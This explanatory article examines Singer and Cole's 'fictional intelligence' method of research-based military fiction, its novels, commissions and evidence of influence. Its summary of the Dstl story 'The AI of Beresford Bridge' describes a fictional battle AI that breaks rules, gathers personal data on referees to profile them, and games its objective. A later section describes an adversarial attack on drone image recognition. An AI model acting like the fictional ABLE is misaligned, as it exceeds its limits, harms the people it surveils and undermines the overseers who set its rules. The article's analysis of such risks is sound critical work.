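# Useful Fiction: Singer and Cole's method of "fictional intelligence" for militaries

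## What fictional intelligence is and the two novels it came from

Fictional intelligence, or FICINT, uses short stories and novels about the future to present real research to decision-makers, mostly in armed forces and governments. The writers invent the characters and events but take the technologies, places and political trends from documents and interviews, which they cite, usually in endnotes. The American defence writers P.W. Singer and August Cole, who also call the method useful fiction, developed it in *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a war between China and the United States. They used it again in *Burn-In* (2020), a novel about artificial intelligence and robots in Washington. Military bodies in the United States, Britain and Australia have since commissioned such stories, and Defense One (2026), a military news site, now publishes a monthly column of the pair's stories.

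The name FICINT imitates the labels intelligence agencies give their sources, such as HUMINT (human intelligence), which comes from people, and SIGINT (signals intelligence), which comes from intercepted communications. In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, Cole and Singer add FICINT to these as one more tool for foresight. The parallel is loose, because an intercepted call can tell an analyst something nobody on her side knew, while a story contains only what its writers made up or learned by other means. FICINT is closer to a way of combining findings and passing them on. When the journalist Wes O'Donnell suggested to Singer that intelligence from fiction is only as good as its author, Singer replied that it is one tool among several, and that research and rules separate it from mere storytelling.

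Cole probably coined the word "FicInt". Wikipedia's *FicInt* traces it to a hashtag he used on Twitter in 2015, and *UK Government Employs Science Fiction Writers To Predict What WW3 Will Look Like* (Moul, 2023) also credits him alone. In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (2025), an interview with Singer and Cole for the defence site War on the Rocks, the interviewer credits both men with introducing FICINT as an analytical tool. These accounts could both be right if Cole coined the word and the two men developed the method together.

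Singer, a political scientist with a Harvard doctorate, works at New America, a Washington think tank. He wrote nonfiction books on private military companies, child soldiers, military robots and cybersecurity before he turned to novels. Cole covered the defence industry for the *Wall Street Journal*, where, according to his Atlantic Council biography, he helped break the story that foreign spies had hacked into the F-35 fighter programme. Their company, Useful Fiction LLC, dates from 2021. Useful Fiction's *Full Content for LLMs*, a page written for language models, lists its services as commissioned stories, graphic novellas, briefings, and narratives for workshops and wargames (exercises in which people play the opposing sides of a conflict under set rules). The company also trains clients' staff to write their own stories.

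### Earlier stories about the next war

Soldiers wrote fiction about future wars long before anyone called it intelligence. Liptak, in *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war*, goes back to *The Battle of Dorking*, a novella from 1871. George Chesney, a British officer alarmed by the German performance in the Franco-Prussian War, wrote it to shake his countrymen out of complacency. A century later a British general, Sir John Hackett, described a Soviet invasion of West Germany in *The Third World War*. Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* described a similar war with far more military hardware. Both books were popular among the NATO troops who would have had to fight that war. Singer mentions Clancy most often, and told Weinberger (2015) with some admiration that Clancy had described a stealth aircraft two years before the US Air Force admitted to having one.

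The closest forerunner to Singer and Cole's method is a less famous novella, *Crisis in Zefra*. In the late 1990s the Canadian military began studying what its army might face in 2025. The resulting scenarios filled reports so long and complex that few soldiers could use them, so the military hired the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder to turn the findings into a story about Canadian peacekeepers caught in a street battle with drone swarms overhead. By 2005, then, a military had already commissioned fiction to convey its research, and Singer and Cole mainly added visible citations.

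Cole had a second route into the field. In 2013 Steven Grundman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, watched his son play the video game *Call of Duty: Black Ops II* and put together a panel, which included Cole, on what art could offer the defence industry. The panel led to the Art of Future Warfare project, which Cole directed from 2014 to 2017. The Atlantic Council opened the project with a public contest that gave entrants until the end of 2014 to write a front-page news report of 1,500 to 2,500 words on the outbreak of the next great-power war. The project later commissioned short stories and published an anthology, *War Stories from the Future*. It used its contests to gather ideas from outsiders, whereas Singer and Cole based *Ghost Fleet*, which Cole was writing in the same years, on their own research.

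### *Ghost Fleet*

Singer and Cole give 2012 as the starting date in the 2025 interview, but their joint 2020 article and Singer's conversation with O'Donnell that year both give 2013. Official Washington was focused elsewhere at the time. *Author Warns U.S. Military to Focus on China* (Nissenbaum, 2015) describes a Pentagon that had promoted the officers who embraced counterinsurgency during a decade of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. Singer and Cole instead expected a contest between great powers, based on Chinese military doctrine, Communist Party messaging, and what they call their gut instincts.

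Making this argument in a novel rather than a nonfiction book let them follow the what-ifs to the end and gave them a chance to reach different readers. Singer told Hsu, in *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars*, that advance copies were circulating among senior officers who had not read the nonfiction. Cole explained to Liptak that the further readers get into a novel, the more they want to finish it, which is not always true of a white paper.

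In the novel, popular unrest has brought down the Chinese Communist Party, and a junta of officers and businessmen called the Directorate rules in its place. Cole told Weinberger that he and Singer deliberately overturned the assumption that the party would stay in power. The Directorate discovers a large gas field near the Mariana Trench, not far from Guam. With Russian help, it plans a limited war to drive the United States out of the western Pacific and then negotiate from strength.

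The attack begins in space, where a laser disables American satellites. Chinese hackers have already entered the Defense Intelligence Agency's network through a gardener's mobile phone. An early hack in the book uses radio waves to reach a computer with no outside connection, a technique that Singer told Weinberger came from the National Security Agency documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Aircraft strike the US bases in Japan. In Honolulu, container ships at the dock release missiles, mines and small drones, and then tanks roll off them to occupy Hawaii. In a review of *Ghost Fleet* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Garretson highlights the scene in which a lone Marine pilot takes on the swarm in an F-35, but compromised hardware in the jet makes him an easy target. The flaw is in microchips that came from China.

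Most of the Pacific Fleet is gone, and no American commander can trust a modern weapon, so the Navy turns to its stored ships. "Ghost Fleet" is the real nickname of the National Defense Reserve Fleet, old ships that the United States keeps in places such as Suisun Bay near San Francisco. In the novel, engineers fit them with lasers and a railgun, a cannon that fires by electromagnetic force. Marines and residents in occupied Hawaii fight with methods insurgents used against Americans in Iraq and Afghanistan. Silicon Valley joins in, along with the hackers of Anonymous and a flamboyant billionaire who sends mercenaries to seize the Chinese space station. The United States retakes Hawaii, and the war ends with a return to roughly the prewar situation.

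The book differs from an ordinary thriller in having about 400 endnotes. Cole and Singer say in *Traveling Back to Look Ahead at the Future of War* that every technology and trend in the book has a documented counterpart. They found contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, drew on wargames they had organised, and interviewed destroyer captains, fighter pilots, Chinese generals and hackers. Singer told Weinberger that documenting everything would also protect him and Cole from the allegations Clancy had faced of receiving classified leaks.

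The interviews sometimes revealed a gap that no document would have shown. Singer said that people at US Cyber Command had not been thinking about what independent hackers might do in a war between states, and the novel turned that finding into a plot. The endnotes support narrower claims than a reader may feel they do. They can show that a chip is open to tampering or that a laser exists, but not that a Chinese government would use both on the same morning and then invade Hawaii.

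### What had come true by 2025

Singer says the stories in the Defense One column "are not predictions", but he and Cole keep a tally of what they call "Ghost Fleet moments", and some came early. Ghost Fleet opens with a confrontation between a US P-8 patrol plane and Chinese forces. In May 2015, a month before publication and about 18 months after they wrote the scene, the Chinese military warned a real P-8 away from a facility in the South China Sea.

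In the September 2025 interview, Singer and Cole said that when they were writing the book, military planners often ignored or glossed over great-power rivalry, cyber weapons, a vulnerable defence supply chain and increasingly autonomous drones. They said all four had since become mainstream concerns. The smaller correct predictions they listed were closer military ties between China and Russia, the Navy's retirement of its railgun programme (too early, in their view) and an eccentric, space-obsessed billionaire's entry into US national security.

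The interviewer had also asked what had not developed as the novel anticipated. Singer and Cole answered that they had lacked room for information warfare and for political division inside America. The book has a movement of isolationist politicians under foreign influence, for which they had a designer make a propaganda poster, but a new edition would include far more on the subject. They did not name a forecast that had failed. The Directorate, whose rise starts the plot, is an obvious candidate, since it never appeared and the Communist Party still governs China. It is fair to treat the Directorate as a premise chosen to make a war possible, but then the novel's record as a forecast covers only the parts that Singer and Cole themselves choose to count.

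Singer also told Seck (2021) that some things in *Ghost Fleet* will fail to come true because leaders read the book and acted on it. If so, the book served its purpose. But if a wrong prediction may be evidence of influence, while a correct one is counted as evidence of foresight, then counting hits and misses is not enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

In 2025 Singer and Cole were more critical of military AI than their reputation for gadgetry might suggest. They compared its enthusiasts in the military to the officers and analysts of the 1990s who thought that information technology would transform war, and they objected to the promise that AI will lift the "fog of war", the uncertainty in which commanders have to act. They said that AI systems have built-in weaknesses in data quality and data sharing, and that adversaries are developing ways to exploit them. They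 also reported two unexpected readings of the novel. A Chinese officer took it as a justification for an American arms build-up, and an American military professor took it as praise of technology. The second reading puzzled them because the Americans in the book lose the opening battle partly through misplaced faith in their machines.

### *Burn-In*

The second novel is set in Washington instead of the Pacific. Lara Keegan, an FBI agent who handled robots as a Marine, gets orders to test a new partner, a walking robot with artificial intelligence called a Tactical Autonomous Mobility System, or TAMS. Bebber notes in *Burn-In* that the robot stands only five feet tall. Keegan has to put TAMS through a burn-in, an engineering test in which a device runs continuously until its faults show. The two end up hunting a terrorist who turns automated systems against the city to expose what he regards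 as the evil of AI.

Singer told Seck that the subtitle, *A Novel of the Real Robotic Revolution*, is a reply to the debate about killer robots. He expects something closer to an industrial revolution, with software and machines entering warehouses, offices and police work. He wanted the novel to be a primer on this change for officials who would never read a white paper on AI. According to figures he quoted, 91 per cent of leaders thought AI was the most important new technology, but only 14 per cent said they understood how it works.

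The book is most specific about jobs. Keegan's husband, a Yale-educated regulatory lawyer, lost his post when his firm replaced 80 per cent of its junior staff with machine-learning systems. Casey (2021), then a law student, singled out this detail in *Duke Law’s Kristen Casey reviews*. Trial lawyers also have little work, because software estimates each side's chances and the two sides settle. The husband now earns money by keeping people company through a virtual-reality headset. Howard and Minter (2021), in *How Robotics Shape Politics*, describe the political consequences. People with little else in common form a coalition against AI, and some of them turn to terrorism.

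Other details are deliberately drab. Keegan's glasses receive data from face-recognition cameras all over the city, but the FBI's network connects badly with the Washington police's older equipment because the two agencies have different budgets and suppliers. Singer and Cole again cite their sources, and a reviewer counted twenty-eight pages of notes (*P.W. Singer and August Cole, Burn-In*, Modern War Institute).

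Within a year of publication, Singer had a list of predictions from this book, too, that had come true. In an early scene, a wheeled delivery robot rolls past Union Station; by April 2021, such robots were delivering groceries in Washington's Dupont Circle. A hacker in the novel changes the chemical levels in a water system, and Singer pointed to a similar attack reported in Florida in early 2021. He also cited the fortified barrier around the White House and the riot police at the Lincoln Memorial during the unrest of 2020, which he and Cole had written as dystopian scenes in 2019. Cole added the shift to remote work and online shopping.

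Some of these correct predictions are more impressive than others. The delivery robot was already on trial when Singer and Cole included it, and their rule that every technology must exist or be in development almost guarantees a good record on gadgets. Remote work did arrive, but because of a pandemic, which Howard and Minter note is absent from the novel. The mismatched police networks have held up better. In 2025, Singer and Cole made the same point about armies when they complained about AI systems that share data poorly.

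The forecast about lawyers is the hardest to score, partly because there is no agreed date for it. Rosenzweig (2020), in *The Ayabmuk World*, gave the book's technologies five to 20 years, a window that opened in 2025, and thought Singer and Cole were more aggressive about the pace than he would be. O'Donnell placed the book's world around 2050, about a generation away. Unlike most of the projections on Singer and Cole's lists, though, this one includes a number, which anyone with law firms' hiring figures can check.

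## How a story is researched and written

Cole and Singer gave the fullest account of their method in their 2020 article. The method centres on constraints they call the rules of the real, which require a story to use recognisable places, existing or developing technology, a near-future setting and research that readers can check. They present these rules, with some advice on storytelling, but not as a sequence of steps. The seven steps described here are therefore a reconstruction, arranged roughly in the order that someone commissioning or writing a story would face them.

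### The finding, the format and the writer

The first step is to decide who should read the story and what they should learn from it. Useful Fiction tells prospective clients that their goals and audiences determine the narrative. Useful Fiction's *What We Do* gives the example of the Norwegian army, which had lessons to pass on from its wargames and exercises on AI and autonomous systems. The firm turned the lessons into a story, "Arctic Night", which a popular magazine reprinted for young officers who would not normally read a report on an exercise.

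A writer needs a story and characters, as well as a finding, before starting. Someone once approached Cole and Singer wanting to write a *Ghost Fleet* for American health care policy. When they asked what the story was and who the characters were, the person did not know, and the project went no further.

Useful fiction has no set format. Cole and Singer's own examples include novels, short stories and graphic novels. They think pictures suit cyber and information warfare, which already mix images with text. The US Army has commissioned graphic novellas on these subjects. In one, *Silent Ruin*, a rival state uses electronic and cyber attacks to cancel out NATO's advantage in conventional weapons.

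The client also has to choose between hiring writers and holding a contest, as the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab has done. Hired writers can be given detailed instructions or left to decide what to write. Cole and Singer like contests because they bring in new perspectives and reveal talent. However, a contest is a poor way to convey a finding the client already has, because entrants will mostly write about what interests them.

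### Research, date and technology

The second step is research, which Cole and Singer treat as the most important rule. The writers search archives, survey experts and interview people, as they would for a nonfiction book. In interviews, experts can also supply the turns of phrase and small habits that make a fictional scene convincing.

Cole and Singer warn against uninformed imagination by describing a session the CIA held with Hollywood writers, whom it had invited to advise it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The writers had no background in terrorism or al-Qaeda, and by this account they produced film plots but little insight into real terrorist plots. The anecdote helps explain what Cole and Singer mean by research, but they give no source for it, and it is weak evidence that uninformed imagination fails.

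Third, the writers choose a date. Cole and Singer take their limit from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that beyond a generation or two so many changes interact that a forecast is closer to magic than to science. They mock weapons programmes and wargames that plan confidently into the 2080s, and point out how useless a forecast from 1980 would have been in 2020. But those forty years are less than two generations, so one generation is the safer reading of the limit. Cole kept to it in "Automated Valor", a story for the British Army about land warfare 20 years ahead.

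The fourth step is to include only technology that exists or is in development. This rule excludes what Cole and Singer call "vaporware", which they say is common in military wargames and programme plans. The rule also covers methods, so a character who breaks into a computer must exploit a weakness that researchers have already exposed. They consider the rule easier to follow than it sounds, since most things that look futuristic are already in a laboratory or in use somewhere.

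But "in development" covers both a product months from sale and a programme that will never deliver anything. The railgun in *Ghost Fleet* satisfied the rule in 2015, and the Navy later gave up on it.

Technology in these stories also has to spread unevenly, as it does in life. In *Burn-In*, robots are common, but Washington still has traffic, crime, homeless people sleeping in its parks, and mismatched FBI and police networks. Cole and Singer use the same setting to make the political argument that a country with deep inequalities at home will compete badly with rival powers. A writer can put an opinion like this into the background of a scene as easily as a documented fact.

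### Characters, setbacks and notes

The fifth step is to find a viewpoint character whom the intended readers will recognise. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body on cybersecurity strategy, worried in 2020 that nobody would act on its 182-page report. It replaced the traditional preface with a story, "A Warning From Tomorrow", about a congressional staffer who has to write legislation after a wave of cyberattacks on Washington. Readers in Congress could picture themselves in that job, and the commission's proposals came directly after the story.

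"Automated Valor" opens with a 24-year-old driving an infantry fighting vehicle under attack. The reader learns only as the fight goes on that Britain has rewritten its citizenship rules and that NATO may be finished.

The writer can use one viewpoint or several. Cole and Singer favour a varied cast, partly because real institutions contain varied people and partly because a second or third viewpoint can expose a bias in the first. A short story seldom has room for several viewpoints, which is a reason to choose its single character carefully. They also recommend conveying background through small details rather than explanation. In *Burn-In*, for example, readers learn about the climate from a character wearing short sleeves on a sweltering day in March.

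In the sixth step, the writers make things go wrong. Cole and Singer borrow the terms "fog" and "friction" from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used them for the uncertainty of war and the many small difficulties that upset a plan. They reject any story in which everything works and the good side wins, and they want an adversary clever enough to deserve the reader's attention.

Their model is "The War That Never Was?", a 2020 story by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, and Michael Morell, a former head of the CIA. In it, China achieves its aims over Taiwan without outright fighting, because it avoids the kind of war American planners had prepared for. Winnefeld and Morell knew far more about the subject than the Hollywood group did.

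The writer's last step is to add notes citing the sources, both to credit other people's work and to help readers find more. Cole and Singer add that notes can make a story more gripping, because the reader discovers that an alarming detail is real. They do not say how many notes a short story needs or who should check them, so a client would do well to settle both in the contract.

### The benefits the authors claim

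Singer and Cole claim three benefits for this work, which the preface to *Stories From Tomorrow* (2023) lists as understanding, action and connection. They wrote the anthology for Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory.

Understanding is supposed to come from synthetic experience, a reader's impression of having lived through the events of a story. A policymaker who knows nothing about quantum computing can follow a character who has to deal with it. Cole and Singer argue that people act when they feel something as well as understand it, and they cite the Solarium Commission's story as an example. By connection they mean that readers share and discuss stories, whereas people don't recommend PowerPoint presentations as leisure reading.

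Support for these claims is uneven. For synthetic experience, Cole and Singer cite academic research on how popular culture shapes views of international relations. For action, they describe what the Solarium Commission hoped its story would do but report no result. For connection, they rely mainly on the reception of their own novel. They also say that stories engage the left and right sides of the brain, which is a popular simplification and adds little to the case.

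### A worked example: "The AI of Beresford Bridge"

"The AI of Beresford Bridge", one of the eight stories in the Dstl anthology, is short enough to follow from research to ending. It begins with a page of factual background on artificial intelligence. According to that page, AI has so far worked largely on specific tasks, but it may develop into artificial general intelligence, a system as creative and as good at solving problems as a person. Such a system would disrupt warfare more than mechanisation did in the last century.

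The note then raises four problems:

- **Permissibility:** what is the machine allowed to do?
- **Accountability:** who is responsible for its increasingly independent actions?
- **Bias:** how can people prevent actions that look right in the machine's model of the world but have a biased outcome in the real one?
- **Explainability:** what should people do when a system is too complex for them to understand its decisions?

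The title refers to a British Army exercise of September 1934. A Mobile Force of tanks and motorised infantry had to cross the Kennet and Avon Canal and raid targets behind enemy lines. Its opponent was a non-mechanised infantry division with horsed cavalry and some armoured cars. The Mobile Force's infantry seized the crossings easily, but by the time the tanks joined them the force had lost surprise, and the umpires ruled that air attack had compelled it to retreat. The umpires were biased against the Mobile Force. The tanks had done so well in earlier training that other troops complained, and the organisers wanted to restore those troops' morale. George Lindsay, the Mobile Force's commander and a leading advocate of armoured warfare, lost his influence over the subject.

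The story's historical parallel simplifies what happened. The preface to the Dstl anthology says that senior British officers ignored the lessons of the exercise while the German army used them to prepare the Blitzkrieg. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart took a similar view of the damage in 1959. But the historian J.P. Harris argued in 1995 that the exercise had not changed the General Staff's favourable attitude to tanks. The month after the exercise, the head of the army decided to form a mechanised mobile division, though Britain did not have enough equipment for it until late 1937.

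The plot is one conversation over tea. Major James Junod has just commanded the red team, the group that plays the enemy, in a wargame called ULTIMATE CHALICE. His mentor, Brigadier Peter Telley, wants to know what happened. The wargame was officially open-ended, but the army's leaders expected it to validate ten years of reform, which had produced small, agile units with drones and machine-learning software. Junod put his force under ABLE, a battle-management AI that began as an American video game studio's creativity engine and taught itself warfare. ABLE decisively beat the reformed force. Telley calls the performance extraordinary but says he can only judge it a loss because so many rules were broken.

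Several plot turns concern what ABLE is allowed to do. ABLE worked within the red team's parameters until they got in the way of the mission, when Junod let it design its own. Telley thinks some of the results may have been illegal, under rules ranging from the laws of war to traffic regulations for driverless vehicles. ABLE also collected personal data on everyone in the exercise, including the referees. It knew which books Telley had been reading and which films his wife liked, and used such details to build psychological profiles and predict what people would do. Junod replies that Premier League analysts do much the same.

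In the oddest episode, ABLE attacks a command post by sending in large drones in groups of four and five and making them collide in the air. The wreckage falls towards the target so unpredictably that the air defences cannot track it. Telley does not know how he will pay to replace the drones, and Junod admits that ABLE "just wanted to win the battle, not the budget wars."

AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. ABLE's use of the drones and the referees' data fits that description. Unusually, a human commander knowingly removed the limits, so ABLE did not have to find a way around them.

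Telley tells Junod that the main complaint is that he abdicated his responsibilities as commander. Junod answers that delegating command to ABLE was itself a command decision. His answer doesn't settle who would be accountable if ABLE devised an unlawful attack in a real war, and neither man raises the question. Junod could say that he had never ordered the attack, and nobody could put ABLE on trial.

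The story introduces explainability through Corporal Tanya Ali, who was trained to haul machinery. ABLE put her in charge of an air-ground weapons company because it had "determined" that she had an affinity for the role. Junod cannot tell Telley how ABLE determined this, and doubts that it could explain itself in terms a person would understand. Ali was brilliant in the role. Junod calls this "zero-shot warfare", after the machine-learning term for doing a task without having seen examples of it, so the reader learns a technical term in the course of an argument about promotion.

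The plot never deals with bias, although Ali's appointment was the obvious place to do so. An AI that selects commanders from personal data could easily favour or exclude people for bad reasons. ABLE's one surprising choice succeeds, so the reader sees the benefit of trusting an unexplained decision but none of the risk.

### How the story fares against the rules

The setting is real, down to the fluorescent light in a British Army office, and Dstl's own Defence Wargaming Centre has a part in ABLE's development. The story gives no date. The PDF edition, Singer and Cole's *Stories From Tomorrow*, has a 2021 copyright line and dates two of the other stories to 2039 and 2045. If this one is set in the same period, it takes place within a generation of when it was written.

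ABLE is the doubtful case under the technology rule. Drones, planning software and the large-scale collection of personal data all existed in 2021, but a system that moves from video games to generalship without re-engineering did not, and the background note treats that degree of creativity as a future possibility. Laboratories were working towards such a system, as Singer and Cole could reply, but if that were enough to satisfy the rule, it would exclude very little.

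Junod is a good viewpoint character because most officers will know what it is like to explain themselves to a superior who has supported their career, and readers need no knowledge of AI to follow the scene. Telley is also a worthy opponent. He argues that an army's rules reflect the society it comes from and that some victories do not justify the methods used to win them, and Junod never really answers him.

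Still, the story favours Junod. He has the last word, warning that adversaries with fewer rules have probably watched the whole exercise through hacked networks. The title also helps his case, since readers who accept the preface's version of 1934 will see Telley as one of the officers who ignored the tank. The comparison is inexact because the innovators of 1934 lost under umpires who favoured the other side, while those in the story win by breaking the rules.

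The story has friction in the office but none on the battlefield. Junod faces an angry general staff, a budget problem and a threat to his career. As far as the reader learns, ABLE loses only the drones it chooses to sacrifice and never misreads a sensor or an opponent. Singer and Cole would probably object if a human hero faced so few difficulties in battle.

The story is weakest on citation. The web edition has no endnotes, and the PDF has no numbered notes, only a closing page of references for all eight stories. That page lists five British government documents, such as the Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy, and the authors' own websites, novels, articles and podcast. The background note quotes one further ministry paper, on teams of humans and machines.

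According to the preface, extensive research and expert interviews went into each Dstl story, but readers cannot find out which expert, if any, thought that colliding drones could defeat an air-defence system. Half a dozen notes, one for each plot development that presents a finding, would have been enough to identify the sources.

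## Who commissions the stories and what is known of their effect

Dstl, which commissioned "The AI of Beresford Bridge", is one of more than 50 organisations that Singer and Cole's firm says it has worked with since 2021. Useful Fiction's *Proven Impact*, a web page of results and testimonials, also lists earlier projects for the CIA, the US Military Academy at West Point and the video game company Ubisoft. Cole told *National Defense* magazine in *Telling Tales* that the demand exists because people across the Pentagon know their usual ways of thinking about the future, and of acting on it, fall short.

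Some clients commission a story to get people to read a report, while others want to explain a technology or persuade their own staff to support a reform. A fair test of success would therefore depend on the story's purpose.

### Reports and technologies

In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission placed a story, "A Warning From Tomorrow," before its 80 recommendations to draw attention to them. Its members and staff had spent a year on the recommendations. Mike Gallagher, a congressman who co-chaired the commission, later said the story was there to make readers understand the possible consequences of inaction.

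Dstl wanted to explain technologies that might matter over the next 20 years. Cole had already written "Automated Valor" for the British Army in 2018, and the laboratory now asked him and Singer for eight stories. Dstl's *Futuristic visions from sci-fi writers offer insights for defence* gives the subject of each. Only "The AI of Beresford Bridge" has AI as its main subject, but related questions run through four others:

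- "A Model Peace" is about the ethics of data and of the models people build from it.
- "The Measure of a Mind" is about detailed behavioural data and its use to manipulate people.
- "Chasing Glory" takes the form of a broadcast by a digital reporter aboard an uncrewed supply convoy under attack.
- "Silent Sky", set in 2040, deals with crowded skies in which drones have different degrees of autonomy.

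The remaining stories cover quantum computing, conflict over green technology, and human enhancement. The human enhancement story depicts a football match between enemy forces, whose enhanced players run at 30 miles an hour.

The British government published the anthology in February 2023, but the text has a 2021 copyright. ChatGPT came out in between, so the AI story reached the public after many readers had begun to form their own ideas of what AI could do. A client who commissions a story about a fast-moving technology should agree on a publication date as well as a delivery date.

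Singer and Cole's *Stories from the Future*, the anthology's government web page, gives the contract number, 1000156167, but no price. Anyone who wants to know what the eight stories cost could quote that number in a freedom of information request. The page also states that the stories are not predictions and that the Ministry of Defence does not endorse the views in them, even when a character speaks for a real body such as Dstl.

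Useful Fiction calls the anthology a US Army commission on its home page and its page for language models, but correctly names Dstl in its case studies. AI assistants asked about the firm may well repeat the error, since the second page is written for them. Both pages also place "MCOE" under the Marine Corps, though the abbreviation normally stands for the Army's Maneuver Center of Excellence. The entries in the firm's client list are therefore worth checking before relying on them, though neither mistake suggests that the firm invents clients.

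### Strategies and reforms

In May 2021 the Australian Defence Force had a 21-page plan to reform its military education, but few people were reading it. Singer and Cole turned the plan into "An Eye for a Storm", a story in which an officer has to evacuate an embassy. The story shows the reformed education in use, which a white paper can only describe.

US Special Operations Command, which oversees the special operations forces of all the American services, bought a larger work, *The Fourth Age*, which combines nonfiction documents with stories for each of the four pillars of the command's strategy. The Marine Corps' special operations command got its own story, "Safe Harbor", in January 2022. For a meeting of the US Air Force's most senior leaders, the firm made fictional objects from 25 years in the future rather than a story with a plot. They included a speech for the service's hundredth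 anniversary and a recruiting poster.

These commissions explain why the firm now claims a fourth benefit, change management. Singer said at an Army conference in October 2024 that leaders can use a story to tell their staff why the organisation must change, and to cast them as the heroes of the change instead of its victims. A story used this way is close to internal advocacy, and the obvious measure of its success is whether people adopted the reform.

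At the same conference the Army previewed its most ambitious commission, a novel called *Task Force Talon*. According to Army Times' *Army taps Ghost Fleet authors to write novel on multi domain warfare* (2024), the book is meant to pass on the lessons of Field Manual 3-0, the Army's main manual on operations. Its hero, Major Derek Washington, joins a new unit in an allied country shortly before a large war reaches it. In the excerpt handed out at the conference, soldiers' families are targeted with AI-generated video and audio. This threat is useful for a manual's readers to consider because a commander can't counter it with a better air-defence system. The Army had not announced a release date when the article appeared in November 2024.

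It is sometimes hard to tell who commissioned a story. *Operation LOCK-IN* (Cole and Singer, 2026) follows a special operations team on a mission that uses technology expected soon. The Joint Special Operations University's press published the book in June 2026 "in support of" Special Operations Command and its annual conference. The press says it published the text as Cole and Singer supplied it and that the views are theirs alone. These details do not establish whether the command paid for the book or chose its message.

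### Exercises and training

The Norwegian army's story "Arctic Night" is the clearest example of fiction used as an exercise report. Useful Fiction says that officials used it in briefings up to the level of the defence minister. The firm also writes stories for people to read before a wargame or conference, so that everyone arrives with the same situation in mind.

Other clients pay Singer and Cole to teach their people to write the stories themselves. In late summer 2022 the two held a workshop at the Joint Special Operations University in Tampa, Florida. According to Engberg-Pedersen (2026), in *Redskab i sikkerhedens tjeneste*, an article for the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen*, forty soldiers had to imagine political and military threats and turn them into short stories. The best were to appear beside Singer and Cole's own in an anthology for American special operations forces.

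Most of the firm's workshops last between half a day and two days. The firm brought in the writers of *Game of Thrones* and a former head of Special Operations Command for Blue Horizons, a US Air Force group that studies future trends. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages American military aid and training for allies, took a more conventional workshop, a course on AI for leaders that covers what the tools are good for, along with security, privacy and ethics.

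### What NATO commissioned

NATO appears on most lists of the firm's clients, usually without details. The best-documented commission is a short story by Cole for NATO's Innovation Hub. In the story, according to The Parliament, a magazine on European politics, robot dogs malfunction in extreme heat and have trouble telling friend from foe. These failures are more modest than ABLE's in the Dstl story, and probably more useful to an officer who might soon buy such a machine. Useful Fiction also holds workshops for NATO. It quotes a chief of staff at Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that plans about 20 years ahead, praising its "quality products" without naming them.

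*NATO 2099*, a graphic novel for the alliance's 75th anniversary, is a separate project. Florence Gaub of the NATO Defense College in Rome coordinated it, and an editorial team combined contributions from 34 writers into one plot. Gaub wanted futures that people were not considering, however unlikely, and looked for ideas that several writers had reached independently, such as undersea attacks. The story is also set 75 years ahead, far beyond the one or two generations to which Singer and Cole limit themselves.

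### The Defense One column

Since February 2026 Singer and Cole have also published stories for general readers in their monthly column, "Fictional Intelligence". The first, "Mission ahead, heavens above", appeared on 9 February. "The Quantum Curtain" followed on 10 March, according to *Useful Fiction*, Singer's dated list of his work. In *Cold comfort* (Singer and Cole, 2026), published in September, a Polish naval commando goes into a bar. *Across the line* (Singer and Cole, 2026), published in October, depicts how US Army infantry, tanks and robots might fight together.

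The opening story, Defense One's *Mission ahead, heavens above* (2026), is about space, but its best scene concerns AI. It is set in the 2030s, during a war between the United States and China. Colonel Scot Shieh leads a raid on a Chinese satellite ground station in Patagonia while other American teams strike launch sites around the world. In reality, Argentina leased the station's site to China in 2012 for 50 years, tax-free.

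Shieh commands from the back of an aircraft through a virtual-reality helmet. An AI battle-management system spots enemy robots, updates everyone's maps and suggests where troops should take cover. When Chinese mortars halt the advance, the system approves a strike by small exploding drones. Shieh pulls up the video from one drone's nose camera to check for himself that the people at the mortars are soldiers.

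He has a good reason, because Chinese hackers recently made the image-recognition system of another American unit in Tanzania classify a civilian bus as an armed robot. A drone then struck the bus, which happened to be empty. Computer scientists call it an adversarial attack when someone manipulates the input to a recognition system so that it gives the wrong answer.

But Shieh looks at the video only after the drones have hit. If the people at the mortars had been civilians, he would have learned of the mistake too late to prevent it. Checking the video also makes him miss a worse problem at a launch site in French Guiana, where a Navy SEAL team has run into hidden robots. The scene gives an officer two questions to argue about that a policy paper calling for "human oversight" can easily leave out. One is whether a human check is any use after the weapon has been launched, and the other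 is how many such checks a commander can make while running several battles.

According to its introduction, Singer and Cole wrote this story, too, in support of Special Operations Command and its university. In at least this case, the column brought work done for a military audience to the public.

### Readers, praise and changed decisions

Useful Fiction's strongest evidence concerns readership. The firm says that "An Eye for a Storm" has had more than a hundred times as many readers as the white paper behind it, and that they include the head of the Australian military and at least seven American four-star officers. It gives no totals, so the story's readership could still be small if very few people read the white paper. Some of the gain may also have come from better distribution, because a popular military outlet reprinted the story and is unlikely to have reprinted a 21-page plan for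 education reform. That may not matter to a client if the story is what made an editor interested.

The firm's many testimonials include praise for its stories and events from a British air marshal, a Canadian commandant, a Lockheed Martin communications manager and Shigeru Ishiba, later prime minister of Japan. The firm chose which testimonials to use, however, and many are about an enjoyable workshop or a gripping novel. The most informative is from Major General Matthew Trollinger of the Marine Corps' special operations command, who says that the work has "already helped drive discussion" on how the command should develop by 2040. His statement describes an effect on officers' discussions rather than on their decisions.

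There is much less evidence that the stories changed decisions. The Solarium Commission is the most promising case because it is possible to check whether Congress enacted its recommendations. Congress put more than 20 of them into the defence act for 2021, including the creation of a National Cyber Director. But the commission included sitting legislators and gave Congress draft legislation, so it might have done as well with an ordinary preface instead of a story. The legislative result doesn't show how much the story contributed beyond the lobbying.

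### The claims for *Ghost Fleet*

Singer and Cole make their largest claims for their novel, *Ghost Fleet*. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, they have said publicly that the book prompted three government investigations into American military vulnerabilities, changes to training programmes and testimony before Congress, and that a $3.6 billion programme of uncrewed ships was named after it. The firm also mentions briefings in the White House Situation Room and in "the Tank", the meeting room of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

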